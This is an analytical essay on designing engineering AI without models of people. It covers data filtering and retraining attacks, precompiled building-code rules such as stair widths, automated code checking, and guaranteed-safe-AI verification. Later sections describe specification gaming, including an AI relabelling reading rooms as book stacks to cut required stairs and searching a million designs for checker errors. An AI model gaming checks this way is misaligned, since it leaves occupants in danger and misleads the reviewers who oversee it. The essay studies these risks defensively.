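Filtering training data more finely removes unwanted knowledge more effectively. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents from the training data left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, left it as good as one trained with about a seven-thousandth. It also made the model slightly worse at biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

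Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models could still recognise medical text almost as well as an unfiltered one, probably because they could distinguish what they had been trained on from what they hadn't. With a little further training, a model filtered by token learned to decline medical questions and answer others. This is encouraging for an AI designer that should notice when a problem becomes one about people and hand it to a human. The designer would be worse at sorting the problems it handed over, since the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

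Retraining can restore the missing knowledge with little data or money. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such an attack costs less than $100 for somebody who already has suitable data. In *DETER* (2026), models of up to about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as unfiltered models. Training a model against medical text, as well as filtering, raised the figure to 2.09 million. These tests measured prediction of text, which may recover sooner than the ability to answer hard questions.

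O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the shortage of good data would slow attackers down, since the collection of biology texts and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Knowledge of people is much easier to find, because any library is full of it. But an engineering company has no reason to attack its own designer. Its problem is that it might teach the designer about people by accident, and restarts help with that as long as nobody retrains the saved state on old projects.

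Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using what it reads during a task. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. A designing AI built this way would understand a specification that explained at length what frightens patients at night. The company would have to check every specification for such explanations, which is Drexler's knowledge metering applied to each job as well as to training.

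A system can also work out part of what its builders removed. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn by filling in missing parts of proteins. They then measured how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations agreed with experiments, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. As the filtered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, agreement for viral proteins still improved by 0.071, compared with 0.196 for unfiltered models. Filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins. Viruses follow the same chemistry as everything else, so knowledge of other proteins carries over. An engineering AI could learn something about people in the same way from chairs, door handles and staircases.

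The greatest difficulty is that facts about people are spread widely through text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, and much less well on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Knowledge of how people think seems similarly widespread. It appears in novels and emails, and also in textbooks, whose writers anticipate students' confusion. A filter that removed all of it would leave very little text, so developers who want a designer with no model of people will probably have to train it on something else, such as measurements, simulations and the shapes of parts. They would then need people, or a separate language model, to specify what it should build.

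## Turning human-facing requirements into fixed rules

People can also write down what a designing AI needs to know about them long before a project begins. An architect who has never seen a burning building can size fire stairs using a formula that other people developed from years of watching crowds.

The stopping-distance formula is a precompiled requirement, meaning a human-facing requirement that somebody has already turned into a fixed rule, number or formal constraint. People study behaviour once and write down the result, and any number of designers can then use it. The formula's reaction time is one such result, and a program can apply it as easily as a 3D printer's overhang limit. Precompiling avoids most of the consultation that the home ventilator needed, because nobody has to answer the same question twice. But the people who write a rule have to guess which designs it will apply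 to.

### Stairs for 500 people

Suppose an AI is designing a 75,000-square-foot (about 7,000 m²) office floor and has to make the stairs wide enough for everyone to escape a fire. The International Code Council's *2025 Oregon Fire Code* (2025) repeats the exit rules of the International Building Code, which most American building codes draw on. It divides the problem into two steps.

The designer first calculates the occupant load, which is the number of people the floor must allow for. A table gives the floor area per person for each use of a space, such as 15 square feet for a room with tables and chairs, 150 for an office and 500 for a warehouse. The office therefore has 75,000/150 = 500 occupants. The designer then allows 0.3 inches of stair width, or 7.6 mm, for each of them:

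500 × 7.6 mm = 3,800 mm = 3.8 m

This is the total for all the stairs serving the floor. If the building has sprinklers and a voice alarm, the allowance falls to 5.1 mm per person and the total to 2.55 m.

The AI can do this without knowing how people behave in a fire, but somebody has to tell it what the floor is for. A call centre or trading floor holds far more people than an ordinary office of the same size. For such spaces, an official may approve the actual number of occupants, with a minimum of one for every 50 square feet. At that density, the same floor would hold 1,500 people and need 11.4 m of stair width.

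Committees can change the result by changing a constant. According to the Houston Permitting Center's *2021 Houston Building Code Changes*, the figure for offices used to be 100 square feet per person. That would give 750 occupants and 5.7 m of stair width, so the revision reduced the required width by a third. Committees also disagree. According to Building Design+Construction's *Clearing a vertical path to safety*, about two decades ago one American code allowed 293 people on a floor with two 44-inch stairs, while a rival code allowed 440.

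### Where the numbers came from

According to *Building Occupant Safety Publications*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the main source for these rules is *Design and Construction of Building Exits* (1935), a report by NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards. For the report, engineers measured the exits of existing buildings and counted the people passing through them, including commuters at Grand Central Terminal, shoppers in department stores and government workers on a fire drill. They gave up at a baseball stadium in Washington because the ramp was over 17 feet wide and they couldn't count the crowd accurately.

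The counts varied a great deal, but the experts who reviewed them kept two figures already in use: 45 people a minute down a stairway and 60 through a doorway for each 22 inches of width. Twenty-two inches was supposed to be the width of a single file of moving people, and the report's only source for this is "experience gained in the Army".

The Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 71.00* relates the old figure to the modern one. At 0.3 inches per person, 22 inches of stair serves 73 people. If 45 people pass every minute, all 73 will have started down in about 98 seconds. The 500 people in the office will take the same time. But the modern ratio may be older than the counts, since an early committee on exits had already recommended 30 inches of stair for every 100 people.

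The National Bureau of Standards admitted that exit rules "must rest on composite judgment", because nobody had enough data or knew how people would act in a fire. For buildings with alert occupants, the experts decided that half the floors above the first would need the stairs at the same time. They checked that the result roughly matched existing buildings and asked architects whether it seemed adequate. They made no allowance for lifts, partly because they couldn't be sure lift operators would stay at their posts.

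Later researchers found the idea of single files too simple, and Pauls, Fruin and Zupan (2007) call it a historical artifact in *Minimum Stair Width for Evacuation, Overtaking Movement and Counterflow*. In the 1970s Jake Pauls filmed evacuation drills and stadium crowds and found that the flow of people depends on a stair's effective width, which is its full width minus about 12 inches. Four 45-inch stairs and three 60-inch stairs both total 180 inches, so both satisfy the 0.3-inch rule for 600 people. Their effective widths total 132 and 144 inches, so the three wide stairs should carry 9% more people, but an AI that optimised its design against the rule would have no reason to prefer them.

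People have also changed since 1935. Collier (2008), in *Exit Width Provisions for Emergency Egress*, found that they have become considerably larger since the original studies, and Pauls and colleagues add that Americans have become less fit. The 2001 attack on the World Trade Center exposed another problem, because firefighters had to climb the stairs while occupants came down. An American standards body then raised the minimum width from 44 to 56 inches for new stairs serving more than 2,000 people.

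### Checking a design by program

Before a program can check a design against a building code, somebody has to turn the words of each clause into a measurement by interpreting the clause and then matching its terms to objects in a model of the building. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) identifies converting human-readable rules into machine-readable ones as the main bottleneck.

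Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, describe a system that uses language models for this conversion. In one example, a rule requires each parking space to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. An expert turns the rule into a flow chart, which exempts some storeys and sends any space longer than 10 m to a human, because a space that long is probably a drawing error. The program then searches the building model, a three-dimensional file in which every door, column and parking space is a separate object with its own properties. It measures each parking space and labels it as passing, failing, exempt, wrongly drawn, or needing a manual check.

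Even a rectangular parking space is hard for a program to measure. The program could read the width that the architect typed in, but that may be out of date. It could measure the outline on the floor, but some architects draw only the painted lines, which don't form a closed outline. It could fit the smallest box around the space, but this gives the wrong answer if the space is skewed. None of the four methods that Anand and colleagues compare can handle a column that sticks out into the space, though any driver would notice it at once.

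In their system, one AI agent plans the checking program, another writes it, and a third runs it on expert-labelled examples and reports the mistakes. This can go on for 30 rounds. The researchers then tested the finished programs for ten rules on 270 labelled objects that the agents hadn't seen, and counted overlooked objects as errors.

| Language model | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% |
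| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed to run on one small machine | 55.6% |

The four models averaged 85.0%, compared with 46.8% when a single agent wrote the program without seeing any examples. The better models did well, but the scores are for the best version each run produced, so they may overstate how well the models perform. A score of 97.6% would still mean about 240 wrong labels in a building with 10,000 checked objects. Ten rules are also too few to show how much of a building code a computer can check, since builders in Singapore, where the researchers work, must satisfy thousands. The average cost of $4.59 per rule with GPT-5.5 excludes the time experts spent drawing flow charts and labelling examples.

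The language model that writes the checking program contains a lot of knowledge about people, but the AI designer, which has no human models, receives only the program, a few hundred lines of code about distances and shapes. Engineers can read this code and test it against the experts' labels before the designer runs it. The strict stance against human models that *Thoughts on Human Models* describes would rule out even this help, but a system that models humans can do less damage if people can inspect everything it passes on.

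### Open texture

Better programming won't remove problems like the column in the parking space. Anand and colleagues point out that a checker runs a fixed set of geometric tests, whereas the people who wrote the rule cared about what a space is for, such as whether somebody can get through it. Architects can draw equivalent spaces in endless ways, so a programmer who extends the checker to one more layout still leaves others it can't handle.

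Legal philosophers call this open texture. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans taking vehicles into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where people can't simply deduce the answer and have to decide. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial.

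The phrase "readily accessible" poses the same difficulty. Under the US National Electrical Code, electricians must be able to reach certain equipment quickly, without using tools, climbing over things, removing obstacles or fetching a ladder. The list ends with "and so forth", which a program can't calculate. Definitions don't always help. One proposal to the International Code Council defines "access" partly by means of "ready access", so anyone applying it has to look up another term.

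A committee could replace the phrase with measurements that a program could easily check, for instance a switch between 0.4 and 1.2 m above the floor with 0.9 m of empty space in front. But the staff of a busy restaurant will stack chairs in an empty space beside a wall, blocking the switch. An inspector who understood the purpose of the rule would have asked where the chairs go.

Anand and colleagues allow "manual check" as an answer in doubtful cases, so the program handles the clear cases and a human decides the rest. This depends on the program recognising which cases are doubtful. It can flag a parking space more than 10 m long because an expert anticipated that case. In the researchers' column example, the program gives the space no label at all, so nobody knows to look at it.

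### Stating the result instead of the stairs

A building code can avoid some of these problems by stating its purpose directly. A prescriptive code specifies features of the building, such as 3.8 m of stairs. A performance-based code requires a result, such as everybody getting out before the smoke reaches them, and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. The International Code Council's *2027 Full I-Code Collection* includes a performance code alongside the prescriptive ones.

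To show that a building meets such a requirement, engineers compare two times:

t(detection) + t(alarm) + t(delay) + t(movement) < t(smoke)

The left side is the time from the start of the fire until the last person is safe. The right side is the time until smoke or heat makes escape impossible. Suppose that in the office, detection and the alarm take 60 seconds, movement takes 98, and the smoke becomes dangerous after 360. The occupants can then delay for up to 202 seconds before they start to leave. People often delay to finish a telephone call, look for their coats, or see whether anyone else is taking the alarm seriously.

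The prescriptive rule gives the AI a width and includes nothing about telephone calls, but here the designer's whole margin depends on those calls. Fire-drill records provide behavioural statistics for an ordinary office, but for a kind of building that nobody has evacuated before, somebody needs a decision model of how the occupants will interpret the alarm and one another's behaviour.

Engineers increasingly use computer models for these calculations, according to NIST. A typical model takes as inputs the shape of the stairs, people's speed, how closely they crowd together and how long they wait before setting off (NIST 2015). The Society of Fire Protection Engineers' *An Overview of Research of Occupant Movement in Building Stairwells* reports that the accuracy of several models varied greatly when researchers compared them with real evacuations. An official therefore has to judge whether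 to trust the result, much as the FAA does when it writes special conditions for an unusual aircraft. A performance-based code lets an AI propose a building with no stairs at all, but approving it requires the evacuation model and the expert that the fixed rule had made unnecessary.

### New designs and old rules

The main objection to relying on fixed rules has four parts:

1. Rules about people record how people behave around designs that already exist.
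2. The rules are less reliable for designs unlike those.
3. People want a powerful designing AI mainly for designs that don't exist yet.
4. Therefore the rules are least reliable where the AI is most useful.

The experts behind the exit rules counted people on ordinary stairs and checked their proposals against ordinary buildings, which supports the opening premise. They learned much more about how fast people walk than about how people decide. A 1977 review for the National Bureau of Standards identified three areas of research on escape from buildings, including how occupants respond to a fire. Only the research on how many people an exit can carry seemed to have directly influenced the federal rules for workplaces.

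But some rules are based on facts about the human body, and those apply even to designs that nobody has seen. A finger that fits into a gap in a press will fit into a gap of the same size in any other machine. The premise is strongest for rules about what people notice, believe and choose.

The International Code Council's procedure for new building uses shows how the second premise works in practice. If the table doesn't list a use, an official picks the listed use that most resembles it. Suppose an AI designs an office where staff on long shifts sleep in capsules beside their desks. The table assigns 150 square feet per person to an office and 50 to a dormitory, so the official's choice changes the required stair width by a factor of three. Neither figure is based on observing people wake up in capsules during a fire.

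The third premise is the weakest. A designing AI can invent many things that users never encounter, such as the hidden parts of an infusion pump, and existing rules about people still work when a familiar kind of staircase is built from a new alloy. The objection holds for new kinds of buildings, vehicles and controls, where the invention itself changes what people do.

One way to handle those requirements is to assume the worst case. Under the Oregon code, a builder may not plan for more than one person in every 7 square feet. An AI that didn't know what its 75,000 square feet were for could assume that density everywhere. The floor would then hold 10,714 people and need stairs with a total width of over 81 m, about 21 times as much as the office. A conservative limit does little harm to a design when it concerns the width of a finger, but this one would make the building useless.

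Developers could also restrict the AI to familiar classes of product. It could then design any office or warehouse, but a building that didn't fit the table would need a human's approval. This is probably the most practical answer, but it rules out the inventions that change how people live. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as familiar, and "familiar" is itself an open-textured term.

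The remaining answer is for people to revise the rules as new designs appear. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code*, due in mid-October 2026, updates several occupant figures with newer data and adds provisions for factories and laboratories that work with batteries. The revision was a large effort, with over 2,300 proposed changes (roughly 15 a week over the three-year cycle) and about 500 committee members, according to the Council's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026). Swanson's *2027 Code Updates to the IBC and IFC* (2024) notes how much technology can change in three years, even without an AI that invents new products.

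Revision also tends to follow disasters. In *The Basis for Egress Provisions in U.S. Building Codes*, Bukowski and Kuligowski mention locked exits in the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911 and a later fire where the crowd blocked doors that opened inwards. A company could learn with less harm by building one example of a new design, watching people use it, and writing the rule before building the rest.

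### Obeying the letter of a rule

Even a rule for a familiar product can fail if the designer searches hard enough for ways around it. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one bad design in every 10,000. An architect who submits five designs will almost never get a bad one approved. An AI that tries a million will find about 100 bad designs that pass, and if those are cheaper to build, it may well choose one.

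In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, then at the University of Sussex, reported a case of this kind. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, and had a program evolve one by trying random changes and keeping those that scored well. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio instead, producing a regular signal by picking up and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The program had no information about people, and the circuit met the written requirement but would have stopped working in another room.

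Human designers do the same with building rules. New York limits the total floor area of many residential towers because a tower's size affects its neighbours. For years, floors that held only machinery didn't count towards the limit, however high their ceilings were. Developers therefore put tall, mostly empty machinery floors in the middle of towers to raise the apartments above them, because apartments with better views sell for more. In 2019 the city began to count such floors in many districts if they were more than 25 feet high, but developers had already built several of these towers.

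An AI would have similar opportunities with the exit rules. The table allows one person per 50 square feet in a library's reading rooms and one per 100 among its shelves. If the AI is scored on usable floor space and may label the rooms itself, it can reduce the required stairs by adding a few shelves to a reading room and calling it a book stack, even if it doesn't know that anyone would find this dishonest.

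The company can prevent this trick by having people assign the labels. More generally, it can keep some checks out of the AI's search and apply them only to the finished design. Conservative limits also help, since a design that exploits a small gap in the rule will still have some margin. But these measures don't identify the gaps. A person still has to check whether the winning design does what the rule was for, so fixed rules reduce the work of human reviewers without replacing them.

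### Guarantees about a modelled world

The most ambitious version of this approach would replace rules about stairs with a mathematical proof that nobody comes to harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets out a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model.

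For the office, the specification might be that everyone leaves before the smoke becomes dangerous. This resembles a performance-based code with a proof in place of the expert's opinion, so it could handle a building that the existing rules don't cover. But the world model would have to include the occupants as well as the stairs and the spread of the smoke, because a proof that left out the occupants could not show whether they escaped.

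The framework allows more than one way to represent people. A world model can assign probabilities to what they do, which requires at least behavioural statistics. It can also allow for a range of behaviour without assigning probabilities to it. For example, the builders might assume only that each person starts to leave within five minutes and walks at 0.3 to 1.5 m/s. A proof would then cover every crowd within those limits, and the AI would learn nothing about why people hesitate. The proof would not cover somebody who goes back upstairs for a laptop. Wider limits would cover more people, but fewer designs would pass.

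The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director, to build such a system. Under the original plan, experts would write and check the world models with help from AI, and a "gatekeeper" would let another AI act only within proven limits. ARIA looked for early uses in fields such as energy, transport, telecommunications and health care. In an electricity grid, people appear mostly as demand that varies during the day, which statistics describe well. A clinical trial is harder to model, because patients forget their pills, drop out, and don't always tell their doctors the truth.

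Critics have doubted that anyone can write a world model accurate enough for the proofs to mean much. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world, since they hold only for the symbols in the model. A proof about the Millennium Bridge could have failed this way if its model had included a wrong assumption about walkers.

A detailed world model would also undo some of the benefit of precompiling. A designing AI given the number 7.6 mm learns almost nothing about the crowds it was based on. If the world model instead contains a simulation of how people interpret alarms and follow one another, the AI can test millions of designs on it and find out what makes people act in one way or another. The builders would have given it a decision model along with the specification. They can avoid this by giving the AI only broad limits on behaviour,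 which would make the building larger and more expensive, or by letting a separate verifier use the simulation and report only whether a design passed. Each report would still reveal a little about people, and this information could add up if the AI submitted a million designs.
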